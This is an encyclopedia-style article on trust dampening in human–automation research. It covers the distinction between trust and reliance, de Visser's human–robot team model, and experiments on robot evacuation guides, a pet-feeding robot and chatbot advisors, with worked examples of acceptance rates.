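# Trust dampening: lowering excessive trust in automated and AI systems

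## Overtrust, reliance and what trust dampening means

Trust dampening is a deliberate attempt to lower a person's trust in a machine when that trust is higher than is warranted. Examples include a warning under a chatbot's answer that it may be wrong, and a lesson that takes trainees through a system's past mistakes. Excessive trust in machines is older than modern AI. In December 1995, an American Airlines jet was descending between mountains to land at Cali, Colombia, when its crew typed part of the code for a navigation beacon into the flight computer. The computer listed the matching beacons, with one at Bogotá, well behind the aircraft, at the top. The crew chose the first entry out of habit. The aircraft began to turn toward Bogotá and soon afterwards flew into a mountain. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), a report for the US Army, opens with this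 case.

We can tell from their account what the crew did, but not how much they trusted the computer. Researchers distinguish this trust from reliance. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) define trust as a person's attitude that an agent (a machine or another person) will help achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the act of following the machine's advice or leaving a task to it. Lee and See took the distinction from a general theory of behavior by the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to action as far as circumstances allow. For example, a pilot may know that an autopilot has worked for years, feel confident in it, plan to switch it on and then do so. But any of these steps may fail to lead to the next. An operator who trusts a system may have no time to engage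 it, or may find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves.

Overtrust is trust that exceeds what a system's capabilities justify. Lee and See plot trust on the vertical axis against capability on the horizontal axis. Trust matches capability along the diagonal, with overtrust above the line and distrust below it. Trust calibration means moving a person's trust toward the diagonal, whether by lowering or raising it.

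Overreliance, underreliance and disuse are errors of behavior. Overreliance means following a system's output when it is wrong, or leaving the system a task it cannot do. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, another of Lee and See's examples, left navigation to an automated system that had malfunctioned, and did not step in as the ship drifted off course and ran aground. Underreliance means rejecting output that is right and would have helped. Disuse means neglecting a useful system or switching it off. Much of this vocabulary goes back to Parasuraman and Riley (1997), who called overreliance "misuse". They found that false alarms were a common cause of disuse, often because whoever set the alarm had not considered how rare the dangerous event was. They also argued that designers and managers can cause both misuse and disuse by automating a job without regard for the people who work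 beside the machine.

### Why trust and reliance need separate measurements

Lee and See write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine" reliance. In *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed research on the correlation between the two and found that, across people, it was quite low on average. Someone who trusts automation more than a colleague does will not necessarily depend on it more.

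A warning can therefore lower the trust people report on a questionnaire without changing how much they rely on the system. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports experiments in which people took advice from AI and human advisors of varying quality. Participants' ratings of an advisor mostly matched how much they relied on it. But participants who got no feedback showed no sign of adjusting their reliance to the advisor's quality, even though their ratings partly reflected it. In another experiment, participants' estimates of how often the human advisors erred followed the advisors' actual records, but their reliance did not.

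Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) said they distrusted AI because of its hallucinations (plausible but invented statements), shallow reasoning and weak mathematics. They still used it heavily because it was always available and nobody would judge them for asking. These students would learn nothing new from a notice that AI makes mistakes, though interviews of this kind don't measure how common such users are.

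The opposite combination also occurs. de Visser, Momen and colleagues (2023), in *Mutually Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Teams*, describe people who put moral questions to a system built on a GPT language model, which they met either as a humanlike robot or as a web page. They rated it highly on trustworthiness and had little intention of relying on it in future. (That is a stated intention, so it is still one step short of behavior.)

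Reliance can also shift when the machine stays the same. In experiments that Dzindolet and colleagues summarize, students saw about 200 photographs of terrain for three-quarters of a second each and judged whether a camouflaged soldier was present. A computer program also judged each photograph. When students saw the program's verdict before answering, they were more likely to err by following it when it was wrong (a probability of 0.27) than by ignoring it when it was right (0.13). In related experiments, students saw the verdict only after answering, and at the end they chose whether a small reward would depend on their own answers or the program's. Even among those who had learned that the program did far better than they had, 81% chose their own answers. The comparison is indirect, since the first design measures errors on each picture and the second measures a single choice about a reward,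 but it suggests that the order of events in a task can lead people to rely too much or too little on much the same aid.

Common ways of measuring trust blur its distinction from reliance. Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, sort the usual measures into questionnaires, behavior, and bodily signals such as skin conductance. The behavioral ones, such as how often people comply with advice, measure reliance rather than trust. A trust score from a questionnaire, meanwhile, does not by itself show whether the trust is deserved. Rehman (2026), in *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, asked 342 AI users in South Korea whether their trust matched their system's performance, but acknowledges that the answers may diverge from actual calibration because the survey did not measure how well the systems performed. Records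 of real conversations show what users typed next, but largely not what they privately believed or later decided (*Signals, Evidence, and Context*, 2026).

### Dampening and repair

de Visser, Peeters and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Theory of Longitudinal Trust Calibration in Human–Robot Teams*, brought the term "trust dampening" into robotics from the psychologist John Gottman's research on couples. They paired it with trust repair, a deliberate intervention to raise trust after it has fallen, such as an apology or an explanation. In de Visser and colleagues' definitions the robot does the dampening and the repairing itself, by acting so as to lower or raise a teammate's trust in it. Later usage is wider. Huang and Li (2024), in *Trust dampening and trust promoting*, a review of the field, count as dampening a display in an automated car that signals uncertainty, and an interface that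 makes people think before they accept advice. On this wider reading an instructor or a printed label can dampen trust as well as a robot can. Huang and Li also object to "repair" as the name for everything on the other side. Repair implies that something broke, and some people distrust a machine from the start.

Dampening lowers trust and repair raises it, and either can move trust away from the right level. Suppose a diagnostic program is right in 80 cases out of 100 and a nurse believes it is right in 95. A warning that lowers her estimate to 80 calibrates her trust, but one that lowers it to 50 makes her error larger. Repair can also make her judgment worse. If her trust fell because the program is poor, a well-made apology can restore trust that she was right to lose.

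A nurse who correctly estimates the program's overall accuracy at 80% may still trust it too much or too little in particular cases. Lee and See distinguish calibration from resolution, which is how finely a person's trust follows differences in capability, and from specificity, which is whether trust attaches to a particular function or moment or only to the system as a whole. Suppose the program is nearly always right about common illnesses but right only half the time about rare ones. If the nurse trusts it at 80% for both, she will doubt it too much on the common illnesses and too little on the rare ones. Lowering her trust further would help with the rare illnesses but make her doubt the program even more on the common ones, so she needs a way to tell the two kinds of case apart.

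### The two acceptance rates

Judging whether an attempt at trust dampening has worked requires two measures of behavior: how often people accept the machine's advice when it is right, and how often they accept it when it is wrong. Appropriate reliance means following the advice when it is right and one's own judgment when the advice is wrong. Someone who relies appropriately accepts most of the right advice and little of the wrong advice.

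A single overall rate of agreement hides this. Raees and Papangelis (2026) explain why in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments on AI advice. Someone who accepts everything from a highly accurate system will often agree with it and often be right, without having judged anything. Agreement may also be coincidence, because the person would have given the same answer alone. Only cases of initial disagreement are informative, and 20 of the 22 experiments could isolate them by asking for the person's own answer, showing the advice, and then allowing a revision. But having to answer first may itself change how people treat advice, as the soldier experiments hint, and few people write down their own answer before they consult a chatbot.

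Thirteen of the 22 experiments reported overreliance and only eight reported underreliance, though ten used a related measure of how often people who start out wrong switch to correct advice. If an experiment reports only how much wrong advice people accepted, almost anything that discourages people from taking advice will look like an improvement.

Suppose a person and a machine disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, and each is right on 50 of them. At first the person accepts the machine's advice on 40 of the 50 questions where it is right and 30 of the 50 where it is wrong. That gives the person 60 correct answers, 40 from accepting right advice and 20 from rejecting wrong advice. Someone then adds a warning, and the person accepts the machine's advice 50 times instead of 70. The number of correct answers could rise, fall or stay the same, depending on how much of the advice the person now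 rejects was right.

| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | All advice accepted | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 40 of 50 (80%) | 30 of 50 (60%) | 70 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| After a selective drop | 38 of 50 (76%) | 12 of 50 (24%) | 50 of 100 | 76 of 100 |
| After a general drop | 30 of 50 (60%) | 20 of 50 (40%) | 50 of 100 | 60 of 100 |

In a selective drop, the person accepts less of the wrong advice but keeps nearly all of the right advice. In a general drop, the person becomes more reluctant to accept any advice but no better at telling right from wrong, so they avoid ten errors by rejecting wrong advice and make ten new ones by rejecting right advice. If *a* is the share of right advice that the person accepts and *b* the share of wrong advice, the number of correct answers is 50*a* + 50(1 − *b*), or 50 + 50(*a* − *b*), which depends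 only on the gap between the two rates. The general drop leaves this gap at 20 percentage points, the same as before the warning, while the selective drop widens it to 52.

The general drop has no net effect here only because the machine is right in exactly half of the disagreements and both kinds of error are equally harmful. With a better machine, the drop would do net harm.

### The main kinds of dampening

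Methods of dampening differ in how much they tell users about the case at hand, and users who learn nothing about it have little basis for lowering their trust selectively. A disclaimer is a general statement that a system can be wrong, and it appears however likely the current answer is to be wrong. An uncertainty cue shows how likely a particular output is to be wrong, using a percentage, a dashboard symbol or a phrase such as "I'm not sure". Instructions, alerts and product names can tell users which tasks a system cannot handle. Training on errors shows users examples of a system's failures so that they can recognize similar ones. Explanations give the reasons for an output so that users can check them, although designers also use explanations to raise trust.

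Cognitive forcing is an interface feature that makes people think about a decision before they can accept the machine's advice. It acts on reliance and may not change trust, but Huang and Li list it under dampening, and it is meant to prevent the same errors. Adaptive systems estimate a user's trust and intervene only when it seems too high. In one experiment in *Adjust for Trust* (2025), users with high trust saw the AI's prediction with a request to consider it carefully, then had to wait ten seconds before entering a decision.

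## The human–robot team model that named trust dampening

In 2018 de Visser, Pak and Shaw published a framework for machines that repair people's trust in them. A surge of experiments on repair followed, according to *A theoretical model to explain mixed effects of trust repair strategies* (2023). In 2020 the three and four other researchers brought trust dampening into robotics, including it alongside repair in a model of how people and robots work together over months or years. Their model is a theory with ten propositions for others to test. They reported no experiment of their own and deliberately left open how to measure trust.

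### Relationship equity

Gottman's research followed couples moment by moment over long periods. One of its tools is the point graph, a running total that rises with each positive expression and falls with each negative one. A rising line means the couple continues to express more positives than negatives, and researchers have linked such a surplus to better outcomes for couples and work teams.

De Visser and colleagues use these points to derive relationship equity, a store of goodwill between two teammates, either of whom may be a robot. They suggest measuring it as the area under the point graph, so the order of events matters. Three positive acts followed by three negative ones take the total through 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 and 0, giving an area of about 9. With the negative acts first, the area is about −9, although both histories end at zero. Overtrust can therefore arise when a robot that behaved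 well at first but badly more recently holds more goodwill than its recent record deserves.

In the model, relationship equity protects trust, so a mistake that would damage a new or bad relationship does little harm to a good one. It also makes teammates less formal. People check less when equity is high, but when it is low they may insist on explicit rules, such as requiring the robot to ask permission before each new task.

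Much of the adjustment happens unintentionally, as people watch the robot, compare what it does with what they expected and revise their expectations. The robot can also adjust trust deliberately, but it needs to estimate how well it is about to perform and how well its teammate thinks it will perform. If the two estimates differ, it can say something to raise or lower the teammate's trust.

### Four outcomes of a prediction

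de Visser and colleagues call an action a trust violation if it does not fit the trust that a teammate has placed in the robot. Before acting, the robot predicts whether it will commit one. They sort the results with signal detection theory, a standard way of scoring yes-or-no judgments.

For example, a robot that carries medicines around a hospital might warn a nurse that it expects trouble crossing a crowded ward. If it then fails, the outcome is a hit, and the robot can refer back to its warning. If it crosses safely, the warning was a false alarm. If the robot gives no warning and fails, the outcome is a miss. Misses most need repair, and de Visser and colleagues suspect that they are the most common outcome in practice. A safe crossing without a warning is a correct rejection. The robot doesn't need to do anything special in that case, though it can keep showing how it works.

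They are ambivalent about false alarms. An unnecessary warning may lead the nurse to guide the robot more closely, which does little harm. But the warning also understates the robot's abilities, and repeated false alarms may lower her trust below what the robot deserves.

How often this happens depends on how rare failures are. Suppose the robot fails on 10 trips out of 100. It warns the nurse before 8 of those, and also before 18 of the 90 trips that go well. She hears 26 warnings, 18 of them false. If she believes every warning, she will think the robot fails on about a quarter of its trips rather than a tenth. If she notices that most warnings are false, she may stop listening and be unprepared for the 8 failures it correctly warns her about. A robot that warned only when it was more confident it would fail would raise fewer false alarms but miss more failures.

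The four outcomes also depend on each warning being either right or wrong. A robot that estimates a 30% chance of failure has not made a mistake if the trip goes well, because its estimate implies that most such trips will. Judging estimates like this requires many trips.

### Six ways for a robot to lower trust

de Visser and colleagues list six methods of dampening, against fifteen of repair. The examples below are invented for the hospital robot.

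| Method | What the robot tells its teammate | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lowering expectations | It may perform badly in the present circumstances | "The ward is crowded, so I may be late." |
| Expressing reduced confidence | It is unsure about the task at hand | "I'm not confident that I can open this door." |
| Providing caveats | It cannot do certain tasks | "I can't carry open containers." |
| Conveying limitations | What it can do, where and under what conditions | "I deliver sealed packages on floors one to three when the lifts are working." |
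| Requesting assistance | It needs help | "I can't find room 12. Could you show me?" |
| Giving timely warnings | A limitation is coming up, so a teammate can take over | "My battery is low. Someone else should make the last two deliveries." |

These methods should affect reliance differently. A caveat about open containers is the same on every trip, and it helps only if the nurse remembers it when she has an open container to send. If the robot expresses doubt about a particular door, she knows when to step in. If it asks for help, it has stopped, and she has to act whatever she thinks of the robot.

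De Visser and colleagues do not clearly separate dampening from transparency. Their text describes a history of the robot's performance as a way to dampen trust, but their table lists performance histories under transparency, along with displays of machine confidence. A robot that says it is unsure is therefore dampening trust, while one that displays 40% confidence is being transparent. They do say that transparency can serve both dampening and repair, but the number of experiments that count as dampening still depends on whether one follows the text or the table.

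### Problems with the definition

De Visser and colleagues define dampening as behavior "aimed at reducing trustworthiness", and trustworthiness as the robot's own ability, integrity and benevolence. Under a literal reading, a robot could dampen trust by becoming clumsier or less honest. That would not calibrate trust, because a teammate's trust and the robot's real ability could fall together, leaving the gap between them unchanged.

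They almost certainly mean trustworthiness as the teammate perceives it. Elsewhere in the paper they write about reducing overtrust and lowering expectations. When de Visser and colleagues restated the model in 2023, they drew dampening as a fall in perceived trustworthiness toward actual trustworthiness.

It is less clear when dampening should happen. The paper calls it "a reactive approach", for use after a machine has made a lucky guess or a mistake that nobody noticed. Yet its main example involves a warning before the failure, and its proposition about dampening refers to "anticipated errors". The term could cover both. A robot can tell the nurse beforehand that it may get lost, or admit afterwards that it found the right room by chance.

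But the four outcomes fit only warnings given beforehand. If nobody notices a mistake, the teammate sees nothing that conflicts with their trust, so by definition no trust violation has occurred and the robot need do nothing, even though it should admit the mistake. A lucky success does count as a violation, because the robot did better than it normally would. If the robot failed to foresee it, the outcome is a miss, which calls for repair, and repair would raise trust further. Huang and Li define dampening by these two reactive cases, although the evidence they list includes displays that prepare people for failures in advance.

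### Two experiments

The theory predicts that a dampening message will lower trust at first but reduce the loss of trust when an error later occurs, because the person already expects errors. De Visser and colleagues call this second effect trust resilience.

Jelínek and Fischer (2023), in *Trust regulation in Social Robotics*, based an experiment on the model. A person teamed up with a humanoid robot about 32 centimeters tall in a game where the robot mimed or described words for the person to guess. A hidden operator controlled the robot. The person could lose a chocolate by guessing wrong, which gave them some reason to care whether they could trust the robot.

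The game had five stages, always in the same order. In the first, the robot showed its competence, and in the second, it referred to objects in the room to create a shared setting. In the third, meant to dampen trust, it disclosed its weaknesses and explained how it obtained and processed information. In the fourth, it was mean to its partner or played against them, and in the fifth, it apologized and behaved well again. Participants filled in a trust questionnaire after each stage.

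Because of technical problems with the robot, Jelínek and Fischer could analyze data from only 14 of the 24 participants. Trust fell after the bad behavior and recovered after the apology. They report no separate test of whether the disclosure lowered trust. Even a clear drop at that stage would have been hard to interpret, because everyone reached it after the same two stages and there was no comparison group without the disclosure. The experiment was also a poor test of resilience, because the robot had warned people about the limits of its abilities but then failed them in a different way, by being unkind. This damaged moral trust but did not significantly change trust in the robot's performance.

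*Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams* (Kox, Siegling and Kerstholt, 2022) came closer, in a study of 64 civilians and 65 soldiers. Participants watched first-person videos of a search through two abandoned buildings. In each building, a small drone flew ahead and reported on each of three floors. One drone stated how certain it was of its reports, and the other did not. The first report correctly warned of danger, with 80% certainty in the version that stated it. On the second floor, the drone reported that the way was clear, with 70% certainty in that same version, but the searcher ran into a thief or a smoking bomb. The drone then apologized to half of the participants. All participants rated their trust before the error, just after it and on the third floor.

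Averaged over the three ratings, both groups trusted the drone that stated its certainty slightly more than the one that did not. On a six-point scale, the civilians rated them 3.62 and 3.36, and the soldiers 3.54 and 3.35. The civilians trusted the two drones almost equally before the error. Just after it, their trust had fallen by about 1.7 points on average, but they rated the drone that stated its certainty 0.43 points higher than the other. Among the soldiers, the difference in how far trust fell was not statistically significant.

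The civilians' results support resilience, but the statement of certainty did not lower trust before the error. Participants had by then heard only one report, given with high certainty, and it had proved correct, so they had little reason to lower their trust. The smaller drop in trust after the error also looks reasonable. A drone that is right 70% of the time when it claims 70% certainty will be wrong in three out of ten such reports, so one error is weak evidence against it, whereas the other drone had called the floor clear without qualification.

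Kox and colleagues call the stated certainty a "preventive trust repair strategy". They also write of its "dampening effect", meaning that it reduced the *fall* in trust. This is nearly the reverse of trust dampening, so a reader searching the literature for "dampening" could easily misclassify the result. In her later dissertation, *Maintaining Human-AI Trust* (2025), Kox still groups preventive and reactive messages under repair, though she adds that maximizing trust is not the aim.

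Both experiments relied on questionnaires. The people watching the house search never chose whether to follow the drone, so the results cannot show whether stated certainty would have kept anyone out of danger or made them hesitate on a safe floor.

### Why an admission of limits can raise trust

A robot that tells a nurse it may get lost gives her reason to trust its navigation less, but also reason to think it honest, because it has admitted a weakness. De Visser and colleagues count integrity and benevolence as parts of trustworthiness along with ability, so one message can lower one part of her trust and raise another. Their examples of dampening include a robot whose automatically generated explanations *improved* trust, especially when the robot was not very capable.

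A questionnaire that adds the parts of trust into one score can hide a fall in one part that is offset by a rise in another. Kox and colleagues asked participants whether the drone gave good advice and whether it cared about their wellbeing. But the answers to all eight questions on the scale tended to rise and fall together, so the data show no direct sign that stated certainty made the drone seem less able and more honest.

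Other experiments make the explanation plausible. In *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots* (2024), a test of a new questionnaire, people rated more transparent robots higher on moral trust (by 0.38 standard deviations, usually considered small to moderate). Ning, Centeio Jorge and colleagues (2026), one of whom had worked on the 2020 model, found support for treating the dimensions of trust as distinct over repeated interactions with a robot. Neither study isolated the effect of a robot admitting that it might fail.

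If warnings make a robot seem honest, people may also start to assume that all is well when it gives no warning. Whether they should depends on how many of its failures it predicts. The hospital robot above gives no warning on 74 trips and fails on 2 of them, under 3%, so the nurse can reasonably relax on those trips. Suppose instead that it predicted only 2 of its 10 failures and raised 4 false alarms. It would then fail on 8 of the 94 trips without a warning, or about 9%, which is barely below its overall rate of 10%. If the nurse stopped watching on those trips because she believed the robot was honest, the warnings would have made her less safe.

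### Newer evidence

Much recent robot research still concerns what a machine should say after it fails. In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025), for example, a medicine-delivery robot responds to a failure with an explanation, an apology and promise, or a denial. But some newer experiments are relevant to parts of the model.

One of them complicates the idea that goodwill cushions trust. Criminal Law Library Blog's *When Humanlike Robots Make Mistakes* describes an experiment, led by Hasan Ayaz and de Visser, in which 50 men each spent about two and a half hours with Pepper, a humanoid robot. The robot's social expressiveness changed how people reacted to its mistakes, in the direction given by the title of Ayaz (2026), *Why a friendlier robot loses your trust faster when It messes up*. Based on the model, one might have expected people to forgive the friendlier robot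 more readily. However, a few hours is short compared with the months the model describes, and trust that falls more steeply from a higher starting point need not end lower.

*The Journey or the Destination* (Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues, 2024), a later experiment on transparency more broadly, did not replicate the cushioning that Kox and colleagues found among civilians. It varied how transparent a robot was and whether the robot reached its goal. The outcome affected trust equally at every level of transparency.

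Behavior after a warning is a more direct measure of dampening. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) had people decide in a simulation whether targets were enemies or civilians, with advice from a robot. They told participants that the robot had limited capabilities and could be wrong. Its advice was random. About two-thirds of participants still changed their minds when the robot disagreed with them, according to UC Merced's announcement of the study (2024). We can't tell from this figure how many would have done so without the warning, but many participants still relied too much on the robot after being told in general terms about its limits.

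De Visser and colleagues' 2023 paper summarizes an experiment with unmanned aircraft in which more specific information worked better. Participants supervised four aircraft whose software identified targets, and could inspect an image before deciding whether the software was right. In one version all four aircraft were always right, while in another, one was right only 70% of the time. Only some participants received information about each aircraft's accuracy.

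People who received the intervention concentrated their checks on the faulty aircraft and made more accurate decisions, while those who didn't inspected its images no more often than images from the others. This is the selective drop in reliance that dampening should produce, though the intervention counts as transparency in the 2020 table. However, people who knew that one aircraft was faulty also trusted the three perfect ones less, and checked them more, than people who knew that the whole fleet was reliable.

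## Users who keep trusting a system that has failed

In some experiments, people lower their trust on their own after a system fails. If they always did, there would be little need for deliberate dampening. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017), in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, asked people online to escape from a virtual office building and offered them a robot guide. They told participants to treat it as an emergency they would survive only if they found the exit in time. Some robots went straight to the exit. Others wandered before finding it, or stopped in a corner with no exit in sight. Participants then entered a second building and chose again whether to use the robot. Of the 30 people who had followed a robot that worked, 29 used it again. Of the 60 who had followed one that failed, about half used it again, and the share who said they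 trusted it fell by 53 percentage points.

In another version, participants could earn a $1 bonus that shrank if they took too long. Reported trust again fell by 53 points after a failure, but 42 of 60 people still used the robot in the second building. They did so even though they had been told that people with a slow robot typically earned nothing, while people without a robot earned about 50 cents. Some used it out of curiosity, some expected it to do better the second time, and some thought any help was better than none. Failure lowered trust equally in both versions, but reliance fell much less when only a small bonus was at stake.

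People also have to notice a failure before they can react to it. In pilot tests, Robinette and colleagues tried a robot that searched everywhere except near the exit, and some participants followed it for more than 15 minutes before realizing it had failed. Others watched a robot bump into a wall repeatedly without understanding it was stuck. The researchers left these failures out of the main experiments, so the results apply to failures that are easy to recognize.

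### A staged fire

The same research group got a very different result in a real building. Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, had 26 volunteers follow a robot to a meeting room without knowing that an emergency was coming. An experimenter secretly steered the robot, which was labeled "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side. It went directly to the room for half of the volunteers and first moved in circles in a nearby room for the other half.

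While each volunteer read an article and completed a survey, the experimenters filled the hallway with harmless smoke, which set off the fire alarm. When the volunteers left the room, the robot was pointing away from the way they had come in and in a different direction from an emergency exit sign, but all 26 followed it.

Only 13 participants had seen the robot get lost, but that is enough to show the failure did not have the effect it had in the virtual building. If half of people would refuse to follow a robot that had got lost, the chance of no refusals among 13 would be about 1 in 8,000. If one person in five would refuse, the chance would be about 5%, so the experiment cannot rule out smaller effects.

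Another 16 people took part in variations on the experiment. An experimenter told some of them that the robot was broken. During the fire, six saw it point toward a dark room with no visible exit, and most of those six did not leave the way they had come in. *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* (Wagner, Robinette and Howard, 2018) reports that 27 of the 29 people whose robot had failed either followed it or stood beside it.

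Following the robot was clearly a mistake only when it pointed to the dark room. People leaving a building tend to use the door they came in by, where crowding can kill, so a good evacuation robot would often send them to an unfamiliar exit. A warning that made everyone ignore the robot and turn back could lead to deaths in a real fire.

### Whether the volunteers trusted the robot

When asked whether they had trusted the robot, 81% of participants said that following it meant they had. Wagner and colleagues suspect that these people worked out their answer afterwards from what they had done. Most had noticed the robot's earlier mistake. Some explained the danger away as part of the experiment, and others saw and smelled the smoke but did not feel in immediate danger. Many never noticed the exit sign because they were looking at the robot.

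Someone who doesn't notice a second exit hasn't considered whether the robot's record makes that exit the better choice, and Wagner and colleagues accept that trust may not have been involved at all. Failing to notice the exit could also explain part of the difference from the simulations. In a virtual version of the same office scenario, the robot asked people whether they wanted it to guide them out, and far fewer accepted if it had taken a roundabout route to the meeting room. The question reminded them that they had a choice, whereas the robot in the smoky hallway only pointed.

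The volunteers may also have trusted the experimenters rather than the robot. A reader commenting on Schneier's (2016) security blog post about the experiment, *People Trust Robots, Even When They Don't Inspire Trust*, suggested that the robot had stood in for the authority figure who told people to follow it. Schneier wanted to know how the robot would compare with a man in a hazmat suit or an obviously panicking student. In its announcement, Georgia Tech Research Institute suggested that the robot itself became an authority figure under time pressure.

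This objection is hard to dismiss because people in a university building can reasonably assume that experimenters won't let them burn, and nobody tested a human guide or an unlabeled machine for comparison. The best evidence against it comes from an experiment by Booth and colleagues, which Wagner and colleagues describe. A robot asked people outside a locked dormitory to let it in, and these people did not know they were in an experiment. About 80% of individuals let it in when it appeared to be delivering food. Fifteen people thought it might be carrying a bomb, and 13 of them let it in anyway. However, the robot had not failed beforehand, and it was asking for a favor rather than giving directions.

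Later evacuation experiments have not settled the question. *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020) went back to a simulation and added a crowd that went a different way from the robot. Participants were more likely to follow the robot if it explained its directions, but a simulation cannot show why people followed a faulty robot in a real building. *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (2023) describes a new procedure in a real building, but the robot makes no staged mistake on the way to the room, so the procedure does not test whether an earlier failure matters. Such experiments are difficult partly because people who know they are in an experiment rarely believe a fake emergency, according to *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*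 (2022). The finding that people follow a faulty robot out of a smoky building therefore still rests mainly on the original 42 volunteers.

### A long run of success

The fire volunteers had known their robot for only a few minutes. Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021), in *The Development of Overtrust*, studied what happens when a system works for weeks before it fails. They asked 110 people to imagine a 28-day safari during which a robot at home fed their cat. Each day, participants chose between a jungle trip, shown as an entertaining video, and a dull drive to a village. They had to go to the village to find out whether the robot had fed the cat and to call for help if it hadn't. The cat could survive two and a half days without food. The robot worked for three weeks and then failed on three consecutive days in the fourth.

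| | Average trust (0–10) | Average checks that week |
|---|---|---|
| Before the trip | 5.0 | – |
| After week 1 | 7.2 | 3.2 |
| After week 2 | 7.5 | 2.6 |
| After week 3 | 7.8 | 2.3 |
| After week 4 | 3.4 | 2.6 |

While the robot worked, users trusted it more and checked less often. Its failure lowered their trust to well below the starting level, but by then 64 of the 110 cats had died.

It is less obvious that participants trusted the robot too much. By the end of the third week, they had checked about eight times on average and had found the cat fed every time. By Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for someone who starts with no opinion, the chance of failure after eight successes is 1 in 10. The robot failed on 3 of 28 days, or about 11%. Someone could have estimated its reliability almost perfectly and still lost the cat, because the three failures came in a row. Checking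 every second day, only slightly more often than the average participant checked in the first week, would have saved every cat. For this robot, checking regularly would have protected people better than trusting it less.

Before the trip, Ullrich and colleagues also showed half the participants a video of the robot preparing food badly and the other half a video of it succeeding. Average trust was initially 3.5 after the bad video and 6.5 after the good one, but a week later it had risen to 6.8 and 7.6. The cat died for 52% of those who saw the bad video and 64% of those who saw the good one, a difference that could be due to chance.

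Customer reviews had an even weaker effect. People who read disappointed reviews started with slightly less trust than those who read enthusiastic ones (4.7 against 5.3), but the gap was gone after a week. After the failure, those who had read disappointed reviews trusted the robot more (3.9 against 3.0). This resembles the trust resilience that de Visser and colleagues predicted, in which early doubts reduce the later loss of trust. The cats died at about the same rate in both groups.

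Ullrich and colleagues conclude that changing what users experience may work better than a verbal warning not to misuse a system. They suggest giving systems small imperfections, such as clumsy grammar in a system that talks, and raise the more doubtful idea of making machines fail harmlessly on purpose.

Their experiment supports only part of this argument, because nobody in it received a warning. The reviews came closest, but they described other people's satisfaction or disappointment and didn't tell participants how to use the robot. The bad video was closer to direct experience, and most of its effect also disappeared within a week. Participants had to weigh both against a robot that then worked every time they looked. An early failure may be a poor guide to a machine that has worked ever since, whether people saw the failure or read about it. The stakes were also imaginary, although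 participants said they would have behaved much the same way in reality.

### What feedback adds

The safari participants could find out whether the robot had done its job, but people who ask a chatbot a question often can't find out whether its answer is right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, by Jones, Wong and colleagues, reports four experiments on how this affects trust. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about science, logic and probability, and then discussed five of them with an advisor. In the first two experiments, the advisor was a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer, whether or not it was correct. Over the first four conversations, the chatbot was always right, right half the time or always wrong. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded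 whether the participant switched to its answer.

The 123 students in the first experiment saw the correct answer after each conversation. The 128 in the second did not.

| Chatbot's record in the first four conversations | Switched to its answer, with feedback | Switched to its answer, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Half right | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

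Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row made no difference to how many people the chatbot persuaded, even though the instructions had told everyone that it might not always be correct. Even with feedback, most people accepted a fifth answer from a chatbot that had been wrong four times. But they had been very unsure about the fifth question, so they had little reason to defend their own answer.

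In a harder third experiment, Jones and colleagues randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not, and dropped the half-right chatbot. Some students talked with the chatbot, while others saw only a one-line hint. The final question was one the student had already answered correctly and with great confidence, and the chatbot always argued for the wrong answer. Among students who talked with it and received feedback, 67% switched if it had been right before and 21% if it had been wrong. Those who received no feedback could not tell the two chatbots apart. Their figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, so it doesn't show that they preferred the worse chatbot.

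The researchers' choice of questions made it hard for students to tell a chatbot that was always right from one that was always wrong. In the first two experiments, each student discussed two questions they had confidently answered correctly and two they had confidently answered wrongly. The chatbot that was always right agreed with the student on the first two and disagreed on the other two, while the one that was always wrong did the reverse. Either way, the chatbot agreed twice and disagreed twice, on questions where the student felt equally sure. Students learned from feedback which answers were right.

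Outside the laboratory, the balance will rarely be so even. Suppose a user correctly answers 80% of yes-or-no questions in a field they know well. A chatbot that is always right will disagree with them on 20% of those questions, and one that is always wrong will disagree on 80%, so the user has a good chance of telling them apart. If the user is right only half the time, both chatbots will disagree with them on 50% of questions, and the rate of disagreement gives no clue. The students did notice some signs of error by themselves. In the second experiment's first conversation, when the chatbot disagreed with them on a question they felt sure about, it persuaded 88% of them when it was right and 54% when it was wrong, but they did not carry their doubts over to the final question.

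### What feedback does to the two acceptance rates

Feedback lowered trust in the bad chatbot and kept trust in the good one high, which a general warning cannot do. It helped people decide which chatbot to trust, but not necessarily which of a chatbot's answers to trust. In the first experiment, where everyone received feedback, participants accepted 76% of right advice and 82% of wrong advice on the final question, a difference that was not statistically significant. They were correct 51% of the time before the last conversation and 47% after it.

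A good record can therefore make people easier to mislead. In the third experiment, all the advice on the final question was wrong, so switching to the chatbot's answer was overreliance. Of the participants who had seen the chatbot proved right four times, 67% switched, compared with 38% of those who had talked to an equally accurate chatbot without feedback. If a system is nearly always right, this extra trust will usually help users, but it will leave them less prepared for the system's rare errors.

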